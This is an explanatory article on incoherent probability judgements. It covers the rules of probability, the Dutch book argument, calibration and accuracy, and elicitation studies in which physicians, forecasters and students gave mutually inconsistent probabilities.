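# Incoherent probability judgements from human experts: what elicitation studies show and how to handle them

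## What makes a set of probability judgements incoherent?

A set of probability judgements is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent if none could. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, describe a weather forecaster who gives a probability of 0.4 for rain on day 1, and 0.8 for rain on day 2 if day 1 is wet. The forecaster also gives a probability of 0.2 for rain on both days. Each judgement looks reasonable by itself, but the three are incoherent because the first two imply that the probability of rain on both days is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

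Probability judgements matter because many decisions depend on events that happen once or not at all, such as an election result, the outbreak of a war or the outcome of an operation. Past frequencies cannot settle the probability of such an event, so analysts ask people who know the subject to state one. This process is called elicitation, and the expert's answer is their stated probability, usually written q.

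### The rules that related judgements must obey

The rules below follow from three axioms and the definition of conditional probability. No probability is negative. A proposition that must be true has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B supposing that A happens, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Most of the example violations come from Lindley and colleagues, and the one for Bayes' theorem extends their rain example.

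- Complements: P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. Stated values of 0.62 and 0.34 leave 0.04 unaccounted for.
- Additivity: if events exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities sum to 1. One of the three authors judged how another would die, and gave heart failure 0.33, cancer 0.27, any other disease 0.23 and unnatural causes 0.12. The total is 0.95.
- Conjunction: "A and B" is never more probable than A, or than B. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the case of an event with probability 0.95 that lies wholly inside another with probability 0.55.
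- Product rule: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Someone puts the chance of developing cancer at 0.40, the chance of dying from it once it develops at 0.70, and the chance of dying from cancer at 0.35. The product is 0.28.
- Total probability: P(C) = P(C|E)P(E) + P(C|not-E)P(not-E). An energy crisis has probability 0.5 if some other event occurs and 0.8 if it does not, and the other event has probability 0.5. That implies 0.65 for the crisis, against a direct answer of 0.7.
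- Bayes' theorem: P(A|B) = P(B|A)P(A)/P(B). Let rain have probability 0.4 on day 1, 0.5 on day 2, and 0.8 on day 2 if day 1 is wet. Then if day 2 turns out wet, the probability that day 1 was wet too is 0.64. A forecaster who answers 0.8 has read the conditional backwards.

The longer rules follow from combining the shorter ones. B splits into "A and B" and "not-A and B", so by additivity neither piece can be more probable than B, which gives the conjunction rule. Bayes' theorem comes from writing the product rule in both orders. Judgements can pass a simple check and still fail a compound one. The judge in the cause-of-death example also gave probabilities assuming a natural death: 0.41 for heart failure, 0.31 for cancer and 0.28 for other disease. These sum to 1, but the ratio of heart failure to cancer is 1.32, when it should equal the 1.22 given by the judge's unconditional probabilities.

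Incoherence is a property of the whole set of judgements, and the rules of probability don't identify which judgement to change. The rain forecaster could restore consistency by raising 0.2 to 0.32, by cutting 0.8 to 0.5, or by cutting 0.4 to 0.25 (or by moving all of them a little, which is roughly what the methods for reconciling such answers do). Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1954 that an inconsistency can usually be repaired in many ways and that the theory of personal probability offers no way of choosing among them.

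Whether incoherence is detected also depends on what the analyst asks. If the questions had stopped after 0.4 and 0.8, nobody could have found anything wrong. Any single probability between 0 and 1 for an uncertain event is compatible with some distribution, so an analyst can find a conflict only by comparing several judgements. Coherent answers to a short list of questions are therefore weak evidence that an expert's opinions are coherent overall.

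### The sure-loss argument

The best-known reason for obeying the rules of probability is a betting argument, which philosophers call the Dutch book. Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti gave it the form that later writers use, along with the word "coherent", in *La prévision* (1937).

According to the Dutch book argument, someone whose probability for A is 0.60 should regard £0.60 as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if A happens. If the same person gives not-A a probability of 0.30, they should be willing to sell a ticket on A for £0.60 and a ticket on not-A for £0.30, taking in £0.90. Exactly one ticket wins, so they pay out £1 and lose £0.10 whatever happens. If the two prices summed to more than £1, an opponent could guarantee a profit by selling them both tickets instead.

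The same betting argument applies to the rain forecaster. De Finetti treated a conditional probability as the price of a bet with a refund. Here, the ticket on day 2 costs £0.80, pays £1 if both days are wet, and is refunded if day 1 is dry. The forecaster buys that ticket, sells a £1 ticket on "both days wet" for £0.20, and pays £0.32 for a ticket that pays £0.80 if day 1 is wet, all at prices that match the stated probabilities.

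| Weather | "Both days wet" (sold) | Day 2 with refund (bought) | Day 1 (bought) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days wet | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| Only day 1 wet | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| Day 1 dry | +0.20 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.12 |

The loss of £0.12 is the gap between 0.32 and 0.20.

The general theorem is that any set of betting prices that violates the axioms allows a combination of bets with a guaranteed loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices that obey the axioms allow no such combination. The argument needs both results, because if coherent people could also face a guaranteed loss, avoiding one would be no reason to be coherent.

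Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics of the Dutch book argument. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek sets out the argument as numbered premises and finds the problems in the non-mathematical ones. One is that a person's degrees of belief match the prices at which they would bet. Another, which Hájek calls the package principle, is that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample to this principle, in which a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 wagers but sensibly refuse to take both.

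The inference from "exposed to a sure loss" to "irrational" can also be questioned. People can decline to bet, and most never meet a bookmaker who is out to ruin them. Hájek has pointed out that a kindly opponent could reverse every bet and give the incoherent person a sure gain. And someone who has no idea whether a mathematical claim is provable might be 50% confident in it. That may fairly reflect their evidence, but it exposes them to a sure loss if the claim is a logical truth.

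The objection that no bookmaker is there to exploit incoherence is partly empirical, and in some places it is false. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied Polymarket, an exchange where shares pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs. Prices for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes should sum to $1, but often they did not. The study estimates that traders extracted about $40 million from such mismatches between April 2024 and April 2025, so anyone who posts incoherent prices in a busy market should expect traders to exploit them. But a market price results from many people's orders and need not be any one person's belief, and an expert answering an analyst's questions has posted no prices.

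A better reply, which goes back to Ramsey, is that the bets reveal an inconsistency. Selling a ticket on A and another on not-A amounts to promising £1 for certain, so a seller who asks £0.90 for the pair has put two values on the same thing, depending on how it was described. That is a fault even if nobody exploits it. Critics still object that the fault is in the person's valuations, and not necessarily in their beliefs. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that the argument has to tie beliefs to preferences, and that preferences are not clearly a matter of what one has reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument does establish a defect in the evaluations, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide the evaluation of options.

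Elicitation needs only a much weaker argument for coherence. Lindley and colleagues observe that the stated numbers must be coherent if anyone is to treat them as probabilities and calculate with them. This requirement comes from how the numbers are used, so it applies even if the expert is perfectly rational in some broader sense.

The betting argument can also be used to measure how incoherent a set of judgements is. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked. They prove that it equals the smallest shift that would make the set coherent, where the size of a shift is the largest change to any one number. If someone gives 0.60 for an event and 0.30 for its complement, the smallest shift is 0.05, since 0.65 and 0.35 would be coherent. In one of their cases, a language model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to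 two adjoining ranges of a stock's return and 0.8167 to the combined range. The discrepancy of 0.0334, spread over three bets, yields a guaranteed profit of about 0.011. The result depends on the betting rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a logarithmic market maker, which makes its measure more sensitive to violations near 0 and 1.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

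Checking whether judgements are coherent doesn't involve looking at what actually happens. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Calibration, unlike coherence, measures how well stated probabilities agree with how often such events occur. Nobody can validate a meteorologist's single judgement that the probability of rain is 2/3, because it will either rain or not. But over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about two thirds. If it rains on half, Lindley and colleagues say that the forecasts still carry information and that a user should treat this meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2.

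Accuracy is how close each forecast is to the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event that does not occur and 0.9 to one that does, for a total penalty of 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. A calibrated forecaster can still be rather inaccurate. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 0.3 every morning is coherent and calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

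Coherence is nevertheless logically linked to calibration and accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that a coherent judge is not necessarily well calibrated, but an incoherent judge cannot be systematically well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.62 and no rain 0.34 on the same hundred days, and uses those numbers on no other days. Calibration would require 62 wet days and 34 dry ones, which add up to only 96. Predd and colleagues prove a related result for accuracy, that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better however events turn out. How closely real experts' coherence is associated with their accuracy is a separate, empirical question.

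### Why inconsistent inputs stop an exact calculation

A distribution over the forecaster's two days has four entries: wet-wet, wet-dry, dry-wet and dry-dry. The stated 0.4 requires wet-wet and wet-dry to sum to 0.4. The stated 0.8 requires wet-wet to be 0.8 of that sum, or 0.32, but the stated 0.2 requires it to be 0.2. No distribution satisfies all three requirements, so a program that treats them as exact constraints cannot find a solution. Paaß (2013) makes this criticism of inference systems that take experts' figures as exact point values, in *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence*.

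The analyst could discard one answer, but the result would then depend on which one. The chance that day 1 is wet and day 2 is dry is 0.08 when calculated from 0.4 and 0.8, but 0.20 when calculated from 0.4 and 0.2. That difference would probably matter to someone deciding whether to put a job off until day 2.

### Noise, bias and log-odds

The alternative is to treat the stated numbers as inexact. Lindley and colleagues compare the analyst to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not quite fit the laws of plane geometry. The surveyor attributes the mismatch to measurement error and looks for the true positions that best fit the readings. Similarly, a noise model assumes that each stated probability q is an imprecise report of a coherent underlying probability π. Nobody observes π, and experts may not have such values in their heads. Repeating a measurement is also harder with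 experts than in surveying, because an expert who hears the same question twice is likely to remember the earlier answer.

Errors in q can be noise or bias. Noise is random variation, which would differ if the analyst asked the same question again. Bias is an average error in one direction, which repeated asking does not remove. Suppose the underlying probability of rain on both days is 0.32. Answers of 0.26, 0.39 and 0.31 on separate occasions are noisy but average 0.32. Answers of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.20 vary little but average 0.12 too low. The forecaster's single answer of 0.2 could result from either noise or bias.

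Wright and colleagues liken coherence to the reliability of measurements. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long gives the same wrong reading every time, while an elastic one gives different readings on different occasions. But incoherence can also come from a consistent bias, without any random noise. If a judge adds 0.05 to every probability, underlying values of 0.6 and 0.4 for an event and its complement become 0.65 and 0.45, which sum to 1.10. A judge who instead reports 0.7 and 0.3 is also biased, but those values are coherent because they sum to 1.

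Models of these errors often replace the probability p with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has about 1.39, and 0.2 has about −1.39, so taking the complement only flips the sign. Lindley and colleagues give two reasons for using log-odds. First, the normal distribution, which is convenient for modelling errors, is unbounded, as are log-odds, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Second, a constant spread of errors is more plausible on the log-odds scale, because people's judgements are more precise in absolute terms near 0 or 1 than near 1/2. An error of up to 1 either way in log-odds can move an underlying 0.5 anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73, but an underlying 0.95 only from about 0.87 to 0.98. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, so the scale cannot represent an expert's claim of certainty.

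## How well do experts' related probabilities fit together in elicitation studies?

Business schools took up decision analysis in the 1960s. The method computes the best option in a decision from the probability and value assigned to each outcome. Ayton and Pascoe note that its proponents there cared more about the computation than about how people arrived at the inputs. In 1975 the psychologist Robin Hogarth reviewed the research on those inputs for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and argued that people are ill-suited to assessing probability distributions because they process information selectively and sequentially, with limited capacity.

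The probabilities of six mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must sum to 1, so anyone who raises one has to lower others. Someone who considers the outcomes one at a time, and has half forgotten the first by the time they reach the sixth, can easily give probabilities that don't sum to 1.

### What the 1975 review rested on

Hogarth cited well over a hundred works, many of them laboratory experiments on how well people estimate averages or revise a probability as evidence comes in. A popular task used bags of poker chips. In a version that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, another holds 300 red and 700 blue, and the experimenter picks a bag at random. Twelve draws with replacement produce 8 red chips and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the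 same amount, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the probability that it is the mostly red bag is 0.97. People typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8. Those answers are inconsistent with the starting probability of 0.5 and the known contents of the bags, so they do not follow Bayes' theorem.

Other work in the review measured calibration and provides little evidence about coherence. For example, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but far more than 2% of the true values fell outside them.

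The participants in the laboratory work were mostly students. The review cited some research on people with relevant experience, including gamblers in Las Vegas and forecasters at the US National Weather Service, but its general claim about human capacity relied on studies of people who had no special knowledge of what they were judging. Tasks involving poker chips may not allow for any such knowledge.

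The journal printed comments by Edwards and by the statistician Robert Winkler. Edwards, whose own laboratory had done much of the poker-chip research, thought the picture too bleak, because people who make serious judgements normally have tools and expertise that participants in the experiments lacked. Winkler drew on his research with working weather forecasters, who do not fit easily with Hogarth's thesis. They state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained, and Wright and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which forecasters' predictions of certain kinds of weather were more accurate than the available statistical techniques. This is evidence of accuracy, but it does not show whether a forecaster's answers to several related questions would agree.

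Hogarth came to agree in part with the critics. In *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), he and Hillel Einhorn reported that the list of known biases had grown since a 1977 review, but they criticised the field's emphasis on error. They still held that judgements can be mistaken, and they objected to a view of rationality that would make the word "error" meaningless.

Hogarth's *Judgment and Choice* (1987), the second edition of the book that grew out of this work, covers much more ground than the 1975 article. It deals with intuitive decisions of all kinds and has chapters on memory, creativity and decision aids. Hogarth also argues that people can educate their intuition. However, the book does not contain a large body of evidence from experts. Tim Smithin, a manager who reviewed it for operational researchers in *Judgement and Choice, 2nd Edition*, complained that most of the examples came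 from controlled experiments, "often with college students", and he kept thinking of complications that would arise in a real company.

Paaß cites the book's 1987 edition for the claim that human experts have "only moderate abilities as probability assessors" and adds that their related estimates are often incoherent. The claim may well be right, but studies that questioned experts support it better.

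### One person's answers and two groups' averages

Researchers can test for incoherence within people, by asking the same expert related questions and comparing the answers, or between groups, by asking some experts one question and others a related question and comparing the averages. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call these direct and indirect tests. They use "conjunction fallacy" only when people judge "A and B" more probable than B in a direct test, and "conjunction error" when the conflict appears only between groups.

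In a between-group test, each person answers only one question, so no one can contradict themselves, but the group averages can still show that some people's judgements are incoherent. Suppose four outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that every doctor in a population would give coherent answers if asked about each outcome separately. Each doctor's four answers would then sum to 1, and so would the four population averages. If a researcher randomly assigns each doctor to one of the four questions, each group's average estimates the population's average for that question. A total well above 1, beyond what chance would produce, therefore implies that at least some doctors would have given incoherent answers to the full set, though it does not show which doctors or how many.

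That inference assumes that reading a question doesn't change the reader's opinion, which is doubtful. A question that mentions an unfamiliar route to an outcome may remind the reader of something relevant. If the reminder raises their probability, they have changed their mind, and their opinions before and after could each be coherent. So the safe conclusion from a conflict between groups is that the wording affected their answers.

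A between-group test can also miss incoherence altogether, because it compares group averages and errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of a profession would give an event and its complement probabilities that sum to 1.2, and the other half would give probabilities that sum to 0.8, every member is incoherent but the averages sum to 1. The test does detect errors that most people make in the same direction.

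Within-person tests have a different weakness. An expert who sees the questions side by side may change one answer to fit another, so the answers can be more coherent than the expert's actual opinions.

### Experts who contradicted themselves

The best-known within-person result comes from Tversky and Kahneman's study of 103 internists, of whom 37 were taking a postgraduate course at Harvard and 66 had admitting privileges at the New England Medical Center. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) ten days after gall-bladder surgery. The physicians ranked six items by how likely each was to be among the conditions she experienced. One item was hemiparesis (partial paralysis), which is very untypical of a clot in the lung. Another combined hemiparesis with dyspnea (shortness of breath), a very typical symptom.

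A patient with hemiparesis and a second symptom necessarily has hemiparesis, so the combination cannot be more probable than hemiparesis alone. Across five problems of this kind, respondents ranked the combination higher 91% of the time on average, and between 73% and 100% of the time on individual problems. Random ranking would produce this error only half the time, so carelessness can't explain the result.

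Few of the physicians seem to have read "hemiparesis" as "hemiparesis and nothing else", which could have explained their answers. Tversky and Kahneman reminded participants in the instructions that the patient could have more than one of the conditions, and at the end they asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood a single symptom. Sixty said they had taken it to be one of the patient's symptoms rather than the only one. Another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, discussed their own errors on the same questionnaire as a group. They didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

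The study also gave the same physicians both kinds of test. Each physician started with problems that listed either the single symptom or the combination, but not both, and then did other problems that listed the two together. The combination's average rank, where 1 is most probable, was 2.8 in the separate lists and 2.7 in the joint ones. The single symptom's average rank was 4.3 in the separate lists and 4.6 in the joint ones. Seeing both items together made almost no difference, which is some reason to take between-group results seriously as a guide to what individuals would do.

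But the researchers paired a typical symptom with an untypical one in each case because they expected this to cause errors, and consulting physicians helped them find the untypical symptoms. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how often doctors are incoherent in general. The doctors who took part also gave ranks instead of probabilities, so the results don't show how large the inconsistencies were.

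A more recent survey, *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022), asked 215 physicians for the probabilities of two independent events and of an outcome that required both. About 168 physicians (78.1%) gave the outcome a higher probability than they gave at least one of the events. This criterion is lenient. If the two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the outcome has a probability of 0.42. A physician who answered 0.5 would violate the product rule but would not be counted, since 0.5 is below both 0.7 and 0.6.

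Doctors' probabilities for a list of possible diagnoses also often don't sum to 100%. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), 84 residents and trained physicians in family medicine, internal medicine and cardiology read about a patient with chest pain and gave a probability for each possible diagnosis. For 65% of them, the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The average total was 137%, and individual totals ranged from 44% to 290%.

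The diagnoses included active coronary artery disease, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux and gallstone pain, according to course notes from the University of California, San Francisco. The charge of incoherence depends on whether the doctors took the diagnoses to exclude one another. According to the notes, they were supposed to, but a real patient can have both reflux and diseased arteries, and a doctor thinking of such patients could give probabilities that add up to more than 100% without contradiction. It would be hard to defend a total of 290% on those grounds.

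The same notes report that doctors' estimates for active coronary artery disease ranged from 1% to 99%, with a median of 65%. This spread shows disagreement between doctors. Each of them could still have been perfectly coherent, although at most a few can have been close to the truth.

The most frequently repeated example in this literature is harder to classify. *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) examined how physicians use mammograms to decide whether to biopsy a woman with a breast mass. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the physicians were told that 1% of such women have cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. They were asked how likely cancer is after a positive result.

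Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive. Cancer is therefore present in 80 of roughly 1,030 positive results, or just under 8%. About 95 out of 100 physicians put it at around 75%. (The sample was an informal one that Eddy took, so the 95 should not be read as a precise rate.)

Eddy supplied three of the four probabilities, and the physicians stated only the fourth. An answer of 75% is incoherent for a physician who accepts the other three, but not for one who privately disbelieves them. For 75% to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.3% instead of 9.6%, or the proportion of women with cancer would have to be 26% instead of 1%. Doctors do sometimes hold opinions that far from the evidence. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey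 of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, when the evidence supported 0.2%. A single inaccurate number is not incoherent, however. Eddy's physicians probably confused the chance of cancer given a positive test with the chance of a positive test given cancer, since their 75% is close to the 80% they were given for the latter. Wright and colleagues describe the finding more generally, as a misunderstanding of how conditional probabilities relate to unconditional ones.

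Asking each person for all four numbers would avoid the difficulty, because each person's figures would be checked only against each other. *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment* did this with 29 physicians and 21 other health professionals at a university hospital. Participants estimated the probability of cancer before and after mammography for a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old patient, each with a breast lump. They also estimated the test's sensitivity and specificity (how often it is positive for women with cancer, and negative for women without). As the title indicates, they gave the test result more influence than it should have had.

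Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. In David Mandel's *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), 43 analysts estimated the probability of a hypothesis and of its complement from the same evidence. After brief instruction, the two probabilities summed to a total closer to 1, and the estimates were closer to the values given by Bayes' theorem.

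Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists judged how likely various futures were for particular countries, such as whether Quebec would secede from Canada. After working through detailed scenarios for each kind of future, the specialists tended to find all of them more likely than before, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures summed to more than 1. Each specialist judged the whole set, so this is within-person incoherence. Tetlock's "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more prone to it than his "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, even though the foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the book. Perhaps scenarios only affect people who are open-minded enough to take them seriously. Either way, the most coherent experts in a group are not necessarily the most accurate.

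### When only the groups disagree

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension.

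The longer description therefore received a probability more than three times as high as the shorter one, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter. The effect was smaller in a second pair of questions, where a 30% fall in American oil consumption in 1983 received 0.22% and the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices received 0.36%.

Each forecaster in the Poland study judged only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves, though people often cite the result as if they had. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland might have given the suspension 0.1%, then read the other version and concluded that the suspension was more likely than they had thought. The result does show that a client who commissioned the forecast would have received a very different number depending on how the question was worded.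 The participants were experts in forecasting, not necessarily in Soviet affairs, so the result is weak evidence about specialists in the subject.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, used the between-group design throughout. In their first study, 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest judged a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

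| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (the remainder) | 19% | 15% |

The second row should be the same in both columns, because the three extra diagnoses were already part of "none of the above" in the short list. Naming them added 19 percentage points, mostly from gastroenteritis. The researchers had told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should sum to 100%, so any doctor who followed that instruction gave a coherent list, whichever version they saw. Checking each doctor's answers would have found nothing wrong, even though the probability of gastroenteritis depended heavily on which other diseases the form listed.

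In the second study, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but the averages sum to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. The argument from averages applies directly here. If each physician's estimates for all four outcomes, asked about separately, would have summed to 100%, a total this far above 100% would be very unlikely.

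Redelmeier and colleagues consider the objection that a doctor might take a question about an outcome as a sign that it was reasonably likely. They reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. They also asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated the probability that he would survive the hospital stay, and half estimated the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. If being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its estimated probability, this total should also have been above 100%.

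The reply counters the objection, but 99% is not evidence that individual students were coherent, because overestimates and underestimates could have cancelled out. Mandel cites an earlier experiment in which each person judged two complementary hypotheses, and the two probabilities added up to 0.916 on average. Those were conditional probabilities, which may be harder to judge than the chance that a patient survives.

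Wording also affects clinical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to another 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. 20% said they would when the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious possibilities.

Lists of causes produce similar conflicts in business. In a study Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported in 1988, professional restaurant managers judged the probable causes of a restaurant's failure. Wright and colleagues summarise the result as a failure of additivity, meaning that the managers' probability for a combined category did not match the total for the causes it contained. They do not say whether the same managers judged both versions, so the result is best treated as evidence about wording rather than self-contradiction. In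 Mandel's 2005 experiments on terrorism, people rated the risk of an attack higher when the question broke it down into different kinds of attack. This too is an effect of description, and the participants were not specialists in terrorism.

Surveys of AI researchers show a particularly wide gap. In the 2023 round, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 rounds found similar gaps. Different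 respondents answered the two questions, so this is another conflict between groups. AI has advanced so far since 2023 that the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gap is still a good reason to be careful with any headline year from a survey that used only one of the two wordings.

### Does knowing the subject help?

When Wright and colleagues looked for research on coherence in experts in 2009, they "located only a few studies". Some have appeared since, but the within-person evidence is still mostly about doctors reading short descriptions of imaginary patients, and several of the problems were designed to provoke errors. So while the studies are good evidence that experts can be badly incoherent, figures like 91% and 78% are a poor guide to how much incoherence an analyst should expect from, say, a panel of engineers answering questions about their own plant.

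However, some evidence suggests that expertise can make probability judgements more coherent. Wright and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which people who considered themselves knowledgeable about soccer and statistics were slightly more coherent than others in two of three tests. Their own 1994 study found much the same for self-rated experts on snooker. Two experiments, from 1968 and 1973, found that people came closer to Bayes' theorem when revising probabilities in realistic tasks than in the laboratory. Wright and colleagues conclude that experts sometimes show the same incoherence as novices, but that specific knowledge may reduce it in some cases.

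Caution seems right because the two bodies of evidence barely overlap. The favourable results come from people who rated their own knowledge, and the improvement in the 1977 study was small. The unfavourable results come from real professionals, but those studies usually had no comparison group of laypeople answering the same questions. A doctor who makes an error on 91% of the problems might do better or worse than a novice, since novices who don't know which symptoms are typical of a blood clot have less to mislead them. The mammography study of 50 health professionals compared physicians with non-physicians and found no significant difference in their estimates of probability or of the test's sensitivity. However, with groups of 29 and 21 people, it could easily have missed a modest difference, and the non-physicians also worked in a hospital.

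Knowing a subject is also different from knowing the rules of probability, and Tversky and Kahneman have better evidence about people who know the rules. They described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of political activism, and asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

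Training made more difference when the question drew attention to the two statements. On a simple rating scale, 82% of untrained undergraduates still rated the combination higher, compared with only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Students with that training presumably knew the conjunction rule already, but those given the longer list, with five unrelated statements mixed in, had little reason to think of it.

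## Which systematic errors in judgement produce incoherence?

Most people who rank the statements about Linda err in the same direction, which suggests bias more than noise. Psychologists have traced this bias to how people estimate probabilities, and the different methods they think people use would produce different patterns of incoherence.

### Judging by resemblance

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people often judge an outcome's probability by its representativeness, meaning how well it matches their picture of the person or process that would produce it. This often works because typical things are usually common. But in a group of 105 students, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, while 83% of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced that often. Repeated divorce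 is part of the stereotype because people think it is more common among actresses than among other women, but it can still be rare among actresses.

Judgements of resemblance need not follow the conjunction rule. Adding a detail to a description cannot increase the number of cases that fit it, but can make it match a particular person more closely. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% put "feminist" first, then "feminist bank teller", then "bank teller". That order is reasonable for resemblance, but most people also gave it when ranking probability, where it is a fallacy.

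The average ranks for probability and for resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two rankings should largely agree on the other statements under almost any theory. The researchers got better evidence by removing the personality sketch and describing Linda only as a 31-year-old woman. Almost everyone then ranked "feminist bank teller" below both "feminist" and "bank teller".

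A detail can also make an event seem more probable by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Of these, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., so age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. The separate probabilities had not changed, but the error rate fell to 29%.

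The same error occurred in forecasts. Students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that drowned more than 1,000 people, while other students gave 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

### Did participants misread the question?

These answers may not be errors if people understood the questions differently from the researchers. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and ranking that as less probable would not break any rule of probability.

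Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by rewording the shorter statement to describe Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was also an active feminist. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the combination higher, and only 16% rated it lower. But merely mentioning feminism seems to have made the statement fit Linda better. When separate groups rated the statements on a scale from 1 to 9, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the combination 4.5. A cleaner control lists "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, which leaves no reason to read "bank teller" as meaning that. Katya Tentori's review, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, reports that this lowered the error rate but that the fallacy remained common.

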